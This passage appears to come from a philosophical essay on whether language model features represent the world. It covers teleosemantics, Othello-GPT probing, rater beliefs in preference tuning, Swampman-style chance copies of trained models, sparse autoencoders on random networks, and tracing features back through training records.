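A model doesn't have to be reliable for its features to represent the world. If it invents a court case, some of its states may have failed to perform their function. Coelho Mollo and Millière think rewards for helpful and harmless answers also depend on the world, since advice has to work to be helpful.

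Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, objects that it would be odd for a "relatively marginal procedure" after pre-training to determine whether a model's internal states are about anything. Most of what makes language models impressive comes from pre-training. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that impressive output and meaning are separate matters, since many simple organisms have meaningful internal states.

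That reply seems right, but the objection points to a limit. Tuning can give functions only to the states it acts on, and Coelho Mollo and Millière restrict their claim to domains where tuning emphasised accuracy. If none of the comparisons used in tuning involved European geography, it's hard to see how they could have given a new function to a feature for capitals that pre-training had already produced.

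### Predicting text by tracking its causes

Coelho Mollo and Millière's second argument, which they make more tentatively, is that pre-training alone can sometimes be enough. There are far more ways to describe a situation than there are situations. Suppose a collection of text states 1,000 facts in 1,000 wordings each. A model that memorised the text would store a million sentences, while one that separated the facts from the wordings would need only about 2,000 items. Limited size therefore pushes a network towards encoding the hidden variables behind the text. Minimising the prediction loss is also mathematically equivalent to compressing the text as efficiently as possible, and the most efficient compression of text about a structured domain reflects that structure.

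This is a good reason to expect hidden variables, but they need not be facts about the world. A sentence depends most directly on what its writer believes and wants to say. If every writer wrongly thinks that Warsaw is still the capital, a model will predict their sentences better by tracking the belief than the fact. But the same facts shape many people's beliefs, so a model that has to imitate a geographer, a schoolchild and a liar might do best to store the true capitals once and adjust the answer for each speaker. Williams considers this possible, but also thinks that a model could rely directly on which words occur together.

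Coelho Mollo and Millière add that pre-training teaches models to pick up new tasks from examples in a prompt. A model shown several colour words with their coordinates in a standard colour scheme can supply the coordinates for another word, and whether its answer is right depends on the colour itself. They suggest that the model in effect optimises for the task while processing the prompt. If so, processing the prompt might select internal states without changing any weights, although that stretches the idea of a selection history a good deal.

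### Othello-GPT

Their main example for the second argument is Othello-GPT, a small transformer that Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained for *Emergent World Representations* on 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8-by-8 board, and each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. The model received only the sequence of squares played, without the board or the rules.

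After training, the model's top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% for an untrained copy. Memorisation can't explain this, because when Li and colleagues trained another copy with one of the four possible opening moves excluded from its games, its error rate was still 0.02% on sequences it had never seen.

They then trained probes to read the state of each square (black, white or empty) from the activations. The best nonlinear probe was wrong about 1.7% of the time, against about 26% for probes on an untrained network. The error rate of linear probes never fell below 20%. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found out why in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*. The model encodes whether a disc belongs to the player whose turn it is ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"), and linear probes for these categories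 were up to 99.6% accurate. So "black disc" was the wrong label for a direction even though the model did track the board. In a 2026 blog post about their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that the contents of a model's states may be partly "alien". The "mine" and "yours" encoding is a mild example of how those contents can differ from the categories researchers try first.

To test whether the model used this information, Li and colleagues edited the activations until the probe's output showed one disc in the other colour. They compared the model's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, counting both illegal moves it predicted and legal moves it missed. The model averaged 0.12 errors per case, compared with 2.68 without the edit. On boards that no legal game could produce, which the training data couldn't have included, the figures were 0.06 and 2.59. Nanda and colleagues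 did about as well by simply adding the "mine" or "yours" direction, with 0.10 errors per case. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) tested seven language models and concluded that all of them learned the board layout.

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that these directions emerged because tracking the board helped the model predict legal moves, so their function is to track the board. Later experiments make it less certain that training selected for tracking the whole board. Nanda and colleagues found that from about the middle of the game, the model sometimes computes the legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where all 64 squares can be read correctly. The model probably also uses shortcuts, although editing the board representation still changed its predictions late in the game.

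Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested how such models generalise by repeatedly fine-tuning them on small artificial tasks in which the right answer depended only on the board. A model that generalised from the board would give matching answers for move sequences that led to the same board, and would tend to give different answers for different boards. The models' answers tended instead to depend on which next moves were legal. This gives some support to a label such as "disc that affects which moves are legal". It doesn't contradict the editing experiments, since a model can use information about the board in its original task without relying on it when learning a new one.

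There is also direct evidence about what training rewarded. At any point in a game, some squares don't affect which moves are legal next. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026) estimated how far different parts of the training signal pushed the model towards representing each kind of square. The signal from the immediate next move clearly pushed it towards representing squares that affected that move (an estimated influence between 2.85 and 12.38), but not squares that didn't (between −4.69 and 2.74).

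Later moves may still depend on the squares that didn't matter, and the network uses the same weights at every point in the game, including points where those squares do matter. So training favoured tracking the whole board, though it favoured some parts more strongly than others.

Even if "my disc on E6" is the right label, the experiments don't settle the question about Paris. In Othello, the list of moves completely determines the board, so the transcript can't be wrong about the board in the way that text would be wrong about a capital that had moved without people noticing. The random games also had no physical board and no players with beliefs. Othello-GPT shows that a network can learn and use a structure that its training sequences never state, but ordinary text depends on both facts and beliefs. Coelho Mollo and Millière themselves treat games as a special case, because games have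 fixed rules and clear conditions for success.

### Relations among features

Williams looks at relations among internal states instead of one feature at a time. A structural correspondence is a mapping f from internal states to things in the world such that whenever states a and b stand in an internal relation R, f(a) and f(b) stand in a corresponding relation S. Researchers have found correspondences like this in language models. Words for similar colours produce similar activations, and activations for historical events lie roughly in order of date along certain directions.

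But such mappings are very easy to find. Of the 3,628,800 ways to pair any ten different activation values with any ten cities of different sizes, one always puts the values in the same order as the sizes. Nobody would conclude that a frog represents asteroids in another galaxy just because distances between its brain states matched distances between the asteroids.

Williams therefore requires the system to exploit the correspondence. This means that later processing must be sensitive to the internal relation, and that the system's success must depend on how well that relation matches the one in the world. Work by Merullo and colleagues provides some evidence for the first condition. They extracted the vector that a model added when it turned "Poland" into "Warsaw", and found that adding the same vector in other contexts could turn "China" into "Beijing". In 37% of cases, however, the vector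 had no effect.

The second condition is harder to establish because patterns of word use also mirror the world. If a model's activations for countries and cities match the true capitals, this may be a side effect of matching the words that people often use together. Williams proposes adjusting the activations to fit either the real relation or the word statistics more closely, and seeing which change improves the model's performance more. This test requires the real relation and the word statistics to differ. Cases like Sydney and Lagos suggest that they do, since people probably mention these cities more than their countries' capitals.

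A 2023 experiment by Chen and colleagues comes close. They pushed activations for city names away from the values that matched the cities' true coordinates, and the models became much worse at naming the right country. But they did not make the comparable change to word statistics. They also scored the models on true answers, whereas Williams argues that a model trained only to predict text succeeds when its answers are probable. For a model tuned on people's ratings, Williams would use truth as the standard, and so relies on the first of Coelho Mollo and Millière's arguments.

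### Truth or what raters believe

*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a paper from the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, applies the same kind of historical theory but arrives at different labels. It concludes that features in a pre-trained model represent statistics about which words occur together, and that fine-tuning then redirects them towards the beliefs people express in text and in their judgements of the model's outputs. The paper adds that a system may not need to represent the world to understand things about it.

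Cojocariu, in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?* (2026, in a journal issue dated 2023), argues that a language model gets its connection with the world from its raters. A frog that mistakes pellets for flies goes hungry, so the animal that represents flies is also the one that suffers from the mistake. A language model's raters are in contact with the world, and training shapes the model to produce text that satisfies them. Cojocariu imagines settlers on Mars with a model trained on Earth. Their use of words like "outside" changes as they adapt, but the model keeps suggesting that they step outside for fresh air until someone trains it on new text.

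This example shows that the model would be out of date, not that it would fail to represent the world. Someone back from a year in the Antarctic may have outdated beliefs about who is prime minister, and those beliefs are false because they are about the world. A state can also be about the world even if someone else selected it. Farmers chose which sheepdogs to breed, but the dogs' brains track where the sheep are, not where the farmers thought they were.

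The sheepdog, however, can see the sheep. A language model has access mainly to what people have written, which makes Cojocariu's other point more serious: a rater compares an answer with the rater's own beliefs. In DPO, each pair of answers contributes this loss:

−log σ(β[log(π(w)/π₀(w)) − log(π(l)/π₀(l))])

Here w is the answer the rater preferred and l is the other one. π gives the probability of an answer under the current model, π₀ gives its probability before tuning, β is a constant, and σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. The facts affect this loss only through the rater's choice of w.

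Suppose the tuning data contains 1,000 questions about capitals, each with one true and one false answer. The raters share the same beliefs, which are right on 980 questions and wrong on 20. One of the 20 is about Poland, which has just moved its capital from Warsaw to Kraków. The raters still prefer "Warsaw", so tuning makes that answer more probable. A feature that tracked the raters' beliefs would favour the preferred answer on all 1,000 questions, while one that tracked the true capitals would favour it on 980 and the rejected answer on the other 20.

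On the historical account, the horse feature doesn't represent "horse or cow at night", because responding to cows at night increased the loss. Here, a false answer that the raters believe earns as much reward as a true one, so repeating their mistakes reduces the loss. The same reasoning therefore favours the label "city that raters believe is the capital".

Coelho Mollo and Millière could reply that the raters were trying to judge accuracy, and that in 980 cases they preferred an answer because it was true. On this view, the feature has the function of tracking capitals, and tuning made it misrepresent Warsaw. This reading is possible, and resembles saying that a few mislabelled borrowers don't change what a credit model's "high risk" output means. But the raters' beliefs explain all 1,000 rewards, including the 20 that truth doesn't explain. The reply also makes the feature's content depend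 on the raters' intentions, which affected the model only through their choices. The belief label seems better supported for answers that raters judge from memory.

The argument depends on the raters sharing their mistakes. If each rater misremembers a different few capitals at random, the model can't learn to anticipate the errors, and tracking the true capitals is the best strategy that training can reward. Some training also doesn't rely on raters' beliefs. A robot controller trained to move a cup is rewarded only if the cup moves, and a program passes or fails a test regardless of what anyone thinks of it. In such cases the training history supports a label about the world much more directly.

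The choice of label matters for monitoring. *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (2024) points out that the people who supply a model's data and ratings can easily distort the truths that reach it. Suppose tuning has produced a feature that researchers label "false statement", but its history supports only "statement that raters would call false". The feature may then stay inactive on the falsehoods that the raters accepted. Researchers could check this by testing the feature on claims that the raters believed at the time of tuning and that later evidence has overturned.

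## Networks with no training history: Swampman and random weights

If raters' beliefs during tuning help determine what a feature represents, two networks with the same weights could represent different things because their histories differ. In 1987 the philosopher Donald Davidson described the extreme case, in which one of two identical systems has no history.

### Davidson's replica

Davidson imagines standing near a dead tree in a swamp when lightning strikes. The lightning destroys his body and, by coincidence, turns the tree into an exact physical replica of him. The replica, which philosophers call Swampman, moves into his house and seems to write articles on philosophy, and nobody can tell the difference. Millikan's *On Swampkinds* quotes Davidson's conclusion that Swampman can't recognise Davidson's friends, since it has never met them, and doesn't mean anything by the sounds it makes.

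Many philosophers find it so hard to believe that Swampman's "horse" state isn't about horses that they reject theories with that implication as less plausible. The causal-historical account has that implication, because neither evolution nor learning produced the state. On the correlational account, the state is about horses from the first moment, since horses would activate it as reliably as they activated Davidson's. It is also about horses on a purely use-based account, because the rest of Swampman's brain would use it to guide actions such as feeding a horse or getting out of its way.

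A milder form of the problem arises for ordinary people too. Cappelen and Dever point out that people care about iPads, which played no part in human evolution. Papineau (2022) replies that selection can also work on culture and, within one lifetime, on connections in the brain. This reply covers iPads but not Swampman, which has no history of any kind.

### Replies to the Swampman objection

The most common reply is that teleosemantics is a scientific theory, so intuitions about imaginary creatures don't count against it. A liquid that looked and tasted like water but had a different chemical make-up would not be water, even if people's first reaction was to call it water. Papineau, in *The Status of Teleosemantics, or How to Stop Worrying About Swampman*, treats representation in the same way and concludes that Swampman is "not even the start of an objection". The comparison is imperfect,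 though, because a chemical test could tell the other liquid from water, whereas no test on Swampman's body or behaviour could tell it from Davidson.

Millikan's reply relies on a view about natural kinds. Cats resemble one another because they share ancestors, which is why a vet who has treated many cats can expect the next one to be similar. Swampman resembles human beings only by coincidence, so on this view general knowledge about human beings doesn't support conclusions about him. Papineau also argues, in the 2022 paper, that the structure of natural kinds builds selection history into representation. This reasoning would justify caution if we didn't know Swampman's physical makeup, but in the story his brain is physically identical to a human one, and that is enough to predict that the two will work the same way. Peters (2014), in *Teleosemantics, Swampman, and Strong Representationalism*,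 adds that dismissing Swampman as fictitious doesn't answer the objection, because a similar argument needs only real organisms.

Lalor (1998), in *Swampman, Etiology, and Content*, explains why teleosemanticists are willing to accept such an odd result. Suppose Lalor is having a heart attack when an exact double appears and clutches its chest too. Something is wrong with Lalor's heart, because selection favoured hearts for pumping blood. Nothing is wrong with the double's, because there is nothing it is supposed to do. The argument about content has the same form:

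1. A state has content only if some standard can make it correct or mistaken.
2. No such standard applies to a thing with no history.
3. So Swampman's states have no content.

Lalor accepts the first premise but thinks the second stops being true almost at once. Suppose Swampman appears just as Lalor is about to shoo away a fly, and a moment later both begin to move a hand. If there is a fly near Swampman too, Swampman follows it with its eyes and keeps waving; otherwise Swampman stops. Lalor claims that by then the states that control the hand are about the fly, because actual contact has tied Swampman to a particular environment.

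According to Landau and Keren, Nicholas Shea accepts that Swampman has no settled content at first, but thinks that its states acquire content as it learns from feedback and its successes become stable. Karen Neander, and Millikan in earlier work, held the stricter view that real learning depends on dispositions with an evolutionary history, so Swampman could only behave as if it were learning.

Shea's answer seems the most reasonable of these. If learning can create content for iPads, as Shea's theory allows, there is little reason to think it can't for Swampman. If one wave of the hand is enough to end Lalor's waiting period, history hardly matters, and the theory is close to the view that current use is enough for content.

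### Ryder's attempt to disarm the intuition

In *Teleosemantics and Swampman*, Ryder reports that colleagues in an informal survey gave Swampman as their main reason for not accepting teleosemantics. Ryder accepts that Swampman's states have no content that could be true or false, and tries to make this easier to believe in three steps.

The first step is to point to cases where people readily accept that history matters. Imagine a machine that moulds any object put into it and produces a small plastic model of that object. If someone puts in a hat, the machine produces a model of that hat. If it malfunctions and produces a blob that happens to look like Elvis, the blob is not a model of Elvis. Ryder's theory is that the cerebral cortex also builds models, by copying patterns of regularity in the environment. On this theory, each structure represents the pattern that served as its template,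 so Swampman's structures, which had no templates, represent nothing.

Ryder points out that these structures still match the world, so an observer can assign contents to them for practical purposes and say that Swampman opened the door because it expected to see Davidson's mother. But the observer can't settle the content this way when a structure fits two things equally well. If Davidson applies his model of a beech to an elm, the model's history shows that it is a model of beeches, so he has made a mistake. Swampman's model has no such history, so the observer would have no reason to choose one tree over the other.

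Ryder argues that Swampman still has perceptions, beliefs and desires, because a state's role makes it a belief, and a state can play that role without having content that is true or false.

Accepting the second step means conceding much to the use-based account. If Ryder is right, an observer can explain nearly everything Swampman does without appealing to history, which is needed mainly to say which of its responses are mistakes.

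### A chance copy of a trained model

The Swampman case can be restated for a neural network. Suppose a computer fills a file with random numbers, and they happen to match every weight of the trained image model that contains the horse feature. This is possible in principle, but it will never happen. Even for a language model with only 70 million weights, stored at 16 bits each, the probability of a match is about 1 in 10^337,000,000. An ordinary copy plausibly inherits the original's content because the original is among its causes, but the original played no part in producing the chance copy.

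The chance copy gives the same captions as the original and responds to the cow at night in the same way, but on the historical account only the original makes an error. Responding to night cows raised the original's loss during training, which was the reason for saying that its feature represents "horse" rather than "horse or cow at night". The chance copy never had a training loss, so, like Swampman with the beech and the elm, it has no history that would make its response an error.

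Shea's reply helps the chance copy less than it helps Swampman. Swampman would start learning within minutes, but a deployed model usually has fixed weights and could caption photographs for years without learning anything. A user might still give the copy a kind of history by finding the file, seeing that its captions are right and keeping it for that reason. The file would then continue to exist because of what it does. Lalor similarly imagines a process that moves Swampman from planet to planet until he reaches one that suits him. But it would be strange if whether a feature represented horses depended on somebody's decision not to delete a file.

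### Label scores in networks with random weights

A network with random weights also has no training history and, unlike a chance copy of a trained network, is easy to make. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis of the time identified brain regions that seemed to respond to emotion. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that several interpretability methods have the same weakness, and that researchers should routinely check whether a method finds the same explanation in a randomised network.

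Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, which they revised for a 2026 conference, ran this check on SAEs. They used Pythia, a family of open language models, in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. They trained SAEs on five versions of the models:

| Version | Embeddings (initial token vectors) | Other weights |
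|---|---|---|
| Trained | trained | trained |
| Step 0 | random, as before training began | random, as before training began |
| Re-randomised, including embeddings | random, with the trained mean and variance | random, with the trained mean and variance |
| Re-randomised, excluding embeddings | trained | random, with the trained mean and variance |
| Noise control | fresh noise each time a token occurs | trained |

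A language model wrote labels for 100 features sampled from each SAE, and the labels were scored mainly with the fuzzing test. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the noise control scored close to chance.

A random network can do this well because it preserves much of the structure of its input. Suppose each input vector is x = Dz, where z is a list of mostly zero quantities, such as which word is present, and the matrix D turns the list into a vector. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z. The same list z still describes the result, with the columns of WD as the directions instead of those of D, and an SAE can recover it. Heap and colleagues found some evidence in small simulations that random networks with nonlinear steps also preserve this structure and may strengthen it.

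The trained and randomised models differed more in their features than in their scores. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens, using the entropy −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, where pᵢ is token i's share of the activity. A feature that responds to a single token has an entropy of zero. In the trained models, entropy rose in deeper layers, and some features responded to many tokens yet had accurate labels. In the randomised models, entropy was generally lower and didn't rise with depth, and features with higher entropy tended to have worse labels.

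For example, one feature from the untrained 6.9-billion-weight model is active only on the word "trainers" in the passages that activate it most strongly, whether they are about staff at a tennis club, equipment for medical training or running shoes. The automated label mentions people who train others, units of measurement and acronyms, but not the word itself, which is the only thing the passages have in common.

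Labels for the randomised networks scored relatively poorly in the smallest Pythia models, but the gap between trained and randomised networks narrowed as the models grew. Earlier work on chess models found that SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that language is unusual because meaningful concepts often correspond to rare words, while a useful chess concept such as a knight fork need not be rare.

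Some interpretability researchers were not surprised by the result. In the forum discussion *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, one participant pointed out that single-token features are the easiest kind to label. The participant also noted that Anthropic had already tried random weights in 2023, on a one-layer model. It had found features for single tokens such as "file" and "nature", but could make little sense of the rest.

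This is a fair criticism of how people interpreted the result, but not of the result itself. Heap and colleagues claim that the average label score often fails to distinguish trained models from random ones, not that SAEs find nothing more in the trained models.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found a measure that distinguishes a trained GPT-2 from one with random weights. They trained 96 SAEs on one layer of the trained model from different random starting points, and looked for features that reappeared with nearly the same decoder direction. About 52% reappeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs. When they repeated the procedure on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable features collapsed, although the labels for its features could still score highly.

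### SAEs with random parts

Heap and colleagues randomised the model and trained the SAE normally. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) instead kept trained models and restricted what the SAE could learn. One version fixed the decoder directions at random values. A "soft-frozen" version let each direction move, but kept its cosine similarity with its random starting point at 0.8 or above. A third version fixed the encoder, which determines what activates each unit.

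They report that these baselines match fully trained SAEs, with 0.87 against 0.90 for labels, 0.69 against 0.72 for picking out a concept with a single unit, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing facts. In the editing test, a successful change makes the model say that Paris is in Japan without changing the language it says Parisians speak. The results for one type of SAE on a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B give more detail:

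| SAE | Variance explained | Picking out concepts | Editing facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

The baselines come surprisingly close to the trained SAE, but no single one matches it on everything. The 0.69 comes from the frozen decoder and the 0.73 from the soft-frozen one. Across all the comparisons, the fully trained SAEs were significantly better at picking out concepts in 21 of 30 cases and at editing in 20 of 30.

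The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than it sounds. If r is a unit's random starting direction and f is a meaningful direction at right angles to it, the unit can move to 0.8r + 0.6f, which has a cosine of 0.6 with f. Two random directions in this model's 2,304-dimensional space typically have a cosine of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues also tested a stricter minimum cosine of 0.95 with r, which allows a cosine of only about 0.31 with f. The scores were then 0.637 for picking out concepts and 0.681 for editing, so most of the performance remained.

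They also tested ordinary SAEs on artificial data built from 3,200 known features. When some features were much more common than others, three of the four designs recovered only 7–9% of the features while explaining about 71% of the variance. They present all this as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not as a case against SAEs.

Later experiments found clearer differences. In *SAE-Audit* (2026), the best SAE feature for each attribute of a clinical trial detected it with an average F1 of 0.399, compared with 0.221 for random directions and 0.137 for neurons. But the SAE was only 1.8 percentage points more accurate than the random directions at predicting whether a trial would be completed, a difference that could be due to chance.

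Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, removed an SAE feature from a vision model, then separately removed the closest feature from a second SAE trained with a different random seed. The two removals changed the output in nearly the same way for 12–70% of pairs, depending on the model and SAE. No pairs matched this closely when the second SAE had random decoder directions. This contrast is much sharper than the one label scores give, though a random direction was unlikely to pass so strict a test.

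### Which account the experiments test

Since a random network can get high label scores, such scores don't show that a feature's content came from training. It is tempting to go further and conclude that the random network's features lack content because they lack a history. But the network also makes no competent use of them. Its predictions are very poor, and nothing in the later layers treats the "trainers" feature as a sign of anything. The causal-historical and use-based accounts therefore agree about random networks, and would disagree about a chance copy:

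| Network | Correlational | Causal-historical | Use-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained model | content | content | content |
| Random weights | content | no content | no content |
| Chance copy of a trained model | content | no content | content |

The correlational account is also consistent with the experimental results. The "trainers" feature does carry information about a word, so "the word 'trainers'" is a true label for it in the weakest sense of representation. Heap and colleagues acknowledge that an SAE may faithfully describe the simple computation that a random network performs. But on the correlational account, a high score isn't evidence that training produced the feature or that the network uses it.

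One version of the random networks may have had some relevant history, because it kept embeddings that training had shaped to work with the layers the researchers then replaced. On the historical account, those embeddings might keep their old functions, as a stopped heart still has the function of pumping blood. This version would then have some history without competent use, the opposite of a chance copy. The noise control had trained weights everywhere except in its embeddings, and its labels scored close to chance. In these experiments, label scores seem to have depended mainly on whether each token had a consistent vector, rather than on whether training had produced the weights.

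The SAE has a training history even when the network doesn't. When Heap and colleagues trained an SAE on a random network, training kept the "trainers" unit because its activity reduced the reconstruction error. By the same reasoning that gives a trained model's features their functions, this unit may have the function of tracking whatever that word adds to the activations. But the unit is part of an instrument for measuring the network, so the network itself doesn't gain a state with that function. Similarly, a thermometer that has the function of indicating a rock's temperature doesn't make the rock represent its own temperature. Gerasimov and colleagues' result supports this distinction, because features that change with the SAE's random initialization probably depend more on the SAE's training than on the model.

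The frozen decoders raise the same question about trained models. Their directions were set at random before the SAE had processed any activations, so training probably didn't give each of them a function in Gemma. Yet the units picked out concepts fairly well. Even in a fully trained model, a researcher needs separate evidence that training gave a particular direction its function.

Only something like the chance copy would separate history from use, and no experiment on its behaviour could show which account is right. Every image produces the same activations in the original model and the copy, every deletion or steering experiment has the same effect, and an SAE trained in the same way on each finds the same features. Further training on the same data in the same order also changes both in the same way, so a theory based on what a system would learn can't distinguish them either.

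The disagreement is therefore about what content is supposed to explain. On the historical account, content explains why a feature exists, and for the chance copy the only explanation is luck. On the use-based account, content explains what the network does with the feature now, and that explanation is the same for both files. A researcher who mixed up the two files could tell them apart only with evidence of where each came from.

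## Recovering a feature's history from training records

Outsiders can trace the origins of only a few research models. Pythia's developers published 154 checkpoints for each model (copies of the weights saved at different points in training), along with the training text, its order and the random seeds. OLMo, another open family, has similar records. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026), for example, used 42 checkpoints of OLMo 3 from three successive stages of training.

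To label a feature by its causal history, a researcher has to find out from training records which examples shaped it and whether its activity on those examples helped the network at the time.

### Tracing activity back to training examples

Let z(x) be a feature's activity on an input x, and ℓ(x_i) the loss on a training example x_i. The gradient ∇ℓ(x_i) lists how the loss would change with each weight, and ∇z(x) does the same for the feature's activity. When training uses x_i at step t, it changes the weights by −η_t∇ℓ(x_i), where η_t is the step size. Multiplying this change by ∇z(x), entry by entry, and adding up the products gives the approximate effect on the feature. Over the whole of training,

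influence of x_i on z(x) ≈ −Σ_t η_t ∇z(x)·∇ℓ(x_i).

The sum covers the steps that used x_i, and both gradients for each step use the weights at that step. If x_i was one of B examples in a batch, its share is 1/B of this amount.

A toy feature has two weights: z = w₁ × outline + w₂ × darkness, where "outline" measures how horse-like a shape is. The target is 1 for a horse and 0 for anything else, and the loss is ½(z − target)². Both weights start at 0.2, and the step size is 0.5. Training uses an image of a horse in daylight (outline 1, darkness 0) and then one of a cow at night (outline 0.5, darkness 1). The last two columns give each step's influence on the feature's activity for two new images with the same measurements.

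| Step | z | ∇ℓ | Weights afterwards | New horse | New night cow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Horse | 0.2 | (−0.8, 0) | (0.6, 0.2) | +0.4 | +0.2 |
| 2. Night cow | 0.5 | (0.25, 0.5) | (0.475, −0.05) | −0.125 | −0.3125 |
| Total | | | | +0.275 | −0.1125 |

The horse example made the feature respond more to horses and also to night cows, which share part of the outline. The cow example then lowered the response to night cows by more than the horse example had raised it. The totals are exact here because the toy feature is linear, but in a real network they are approximate. The cow example has the largest influence on the response to night cows, even though the feature is being trained not to respond to them, so influence alone doesn't show what training selected the feature to track.

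Computing the exact sum requires the weights at every step, but Pythia has only 154 checkpoints for 143,000 steps. A researcher has to either assume that the gradients changed little between checkpoints or repeat the training run. Most developers use an optimiser such as Adam, which rescales each weight's change using running averages of its past gradients. In step 2 above, ordinary gradient descent moves the second weight twice as far as the first, whereas Adam would move both equally far if that were its first step. If the averages weren't saved, a researcher has to estimate how far each weight moved.

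A common alternative replaces the sum over steps with a single calculation:

influence ≈ −∇z(x)·H⁻¹∇ℓ(x_i)

Here H is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. The formula estimates how the feature would change if x_i counted slightly more in training. Its derivation assumes the weights are at a minimum of the loss.

### A test on attention heads

In *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Chen, Luo and Pan (2026) applied the second formula to attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between tokens. They replaced z(x) with a measure of how well a head performs its function and considered only that head's weights. They mainly studied induction heads, which continue repeated sequences. If a text contains A followed by B and then A again, an induction head makes B more likely to come next.

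For Pythia-14M, they scored all 1,024,000 text samples from steps 1,000 to 1,999, the period in which one such head formed, and selected the 100,000 with the most influence. When they retrained the model, ignoring the gradients from those samples suppressed or delayed the head, and repeating the samples made it form sooner. Ignoring or repeating random samples had little effect. Experiments on three larger models, up to 160 million weights, gave similar results. The retraining is much better evidence than the scores, which assume that the model is near a minimum of its loss, because a model at step 1,000 of 143,000 is far from one.

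The most influential samples included XML, LaTeX, code and strings such as "AczgAczgAczg". Their repetition seems to have mattered more than their subject, because new synthetic passages with similar repetitive structures also raised the head's score, by about 10–16% across the four models. The training history therefore supports the label that researchers already used, roughly "copy what followed last time", over "XML detector", which a researcher might have chosen from the samples alone.

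The head did not depend on any small group of samples. It eventually became about equally strong with or without the interventions, and it still strengthened when Chen and colleagues masked 95% of the samples in the period.

The recovered history also seems to be that of the mechanism more than of any single head. The samples selected for one induction head influenced other induction heads about ten times as strongly as they influenced unrelated heads. In Pythia-160M, some heads lost much of their induction behaviour after an intervention while others gained it. The records may therefore explain why the network has induction heads but not why a particular head is one, which is a difficulty for a theory that assigns functions to individual units.

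Tracing took 11.6 GPU-hours for Pythia-14M and 384 for OLMo-2-7B. Chen and colleagues didn't retrain the OLMo models to test the results. They also tried the method on two SAE features in Pythia-70M. The top samples for one feature were full of LaTeX and those for the other had many line breaks, which matched what the features appeared to respond to. They checked this match only qualitatively, without retraining.

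For SAE features, the framework uses the SAE's encoder and decoder weights, so the scores seem to describe what would change the SAE unit rather than what produced the corresponding direction in Pythia. Labeling the direction by its history would require gradients through Pythia's own earlier layers.

### Following features across checkpoints

To follow a feature through training, a researcher has to identify the same feature at different checkpoints. SAEs trained separately on each checkpoint produce separate lists of units that may not match. A single frozen SAE avoids that problem but fits worse as the model's activations change. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) analyses this trade-off with a simplified, linear version of an SAE. Adapting the SAE can restore its accuracy, but its individual features may not stay the same.

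Crosscoders are a compromise. A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder trained on several checkpoints at once:

f(x) = σ(Σ_c a_c(x)W_enc,c + b_enc)

â_c(x) = f(x)W_dec,c + b_dec,c

Here a_c(x) is the activation vector at checkpoint c, and â_c(x) is its reconstruction. Each checkpoint has its own encoder and decoder matrices, but all checkpoints share one list of feature values, f(x). The length of a feature's row in W_dec,c indicates how strongly checkpoint c contains that feature.

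Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, trained crosscoders on 32 checkpoints of Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B. Some features were present in the random starting weights, weakened and recovered around step 128, and then gradually faded. Most of the others began to form around step 1,000. At about that point, most features also turned sharply, nearly at right angles to their earlier directions, and then rotated more slowly.

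Most features that formed during training lasted for more than 60% of the checkpoints. That is close to the maximum for a feature that formed at step 1,000, which could appear in at most 66% because 11 of the 32 checkpoints come before that step. Features that respond to the previous token appeared at around steps 1,000–5,000, and those involved in copying repeated sequences mostly appeared at steps 10,000–100,000. Features rarely split, and those that did were highly active.

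These results provide less evidence about whether features change what they respond to. A crosscoder gives each feature almost the same activity pattern at every checkpoint, so it can show a feature strengthening or rotating but not starting to respond to something different. A neuron that went from detecting "iy" to detecting "do it yourself" would show up as several features, with some fading as others grew. The method also treats two directions as the same feature because they are active on the same inputs. That standard is correlational, while a historical account would presumably need to establish whether the later direction developed from the earlier one.

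Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, measured something closer to selection, namely how much each feature affected the model's answers at different checkpoints. They estimated the effect of deleting a feature on tests of subject–verb agreement. They then divided the size of the effect at each checkpoint by the total across three checkpoints. The table gives these shares for three features of Pythia-1B after training on 1, 4 and 286 billion tokens:

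| What the feature detects | 1 billion | 4 billion | 286 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word piece "ans", as in "vans" | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| Plural nouns for people | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

During training, features for grammatical classes tended to replace features for particular word pieces, and the changes continued after accuracy had levelled off. In BLOOM, a multilingual model, features shared by several languages tended to replace features specific to one language.

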